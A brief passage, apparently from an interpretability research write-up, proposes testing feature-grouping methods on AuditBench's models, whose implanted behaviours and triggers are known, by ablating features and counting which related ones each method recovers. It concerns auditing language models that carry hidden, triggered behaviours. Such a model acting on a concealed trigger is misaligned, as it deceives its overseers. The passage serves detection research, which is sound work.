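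Researchers could test grouping methods directly on AuditBench's models. They know which behaviour each model has and how to trigger it, so they could use ablation to identify the features that contribute to it. They could then give each method one of those features and count how many of the others it finds and how many irrelevant ones it adds.
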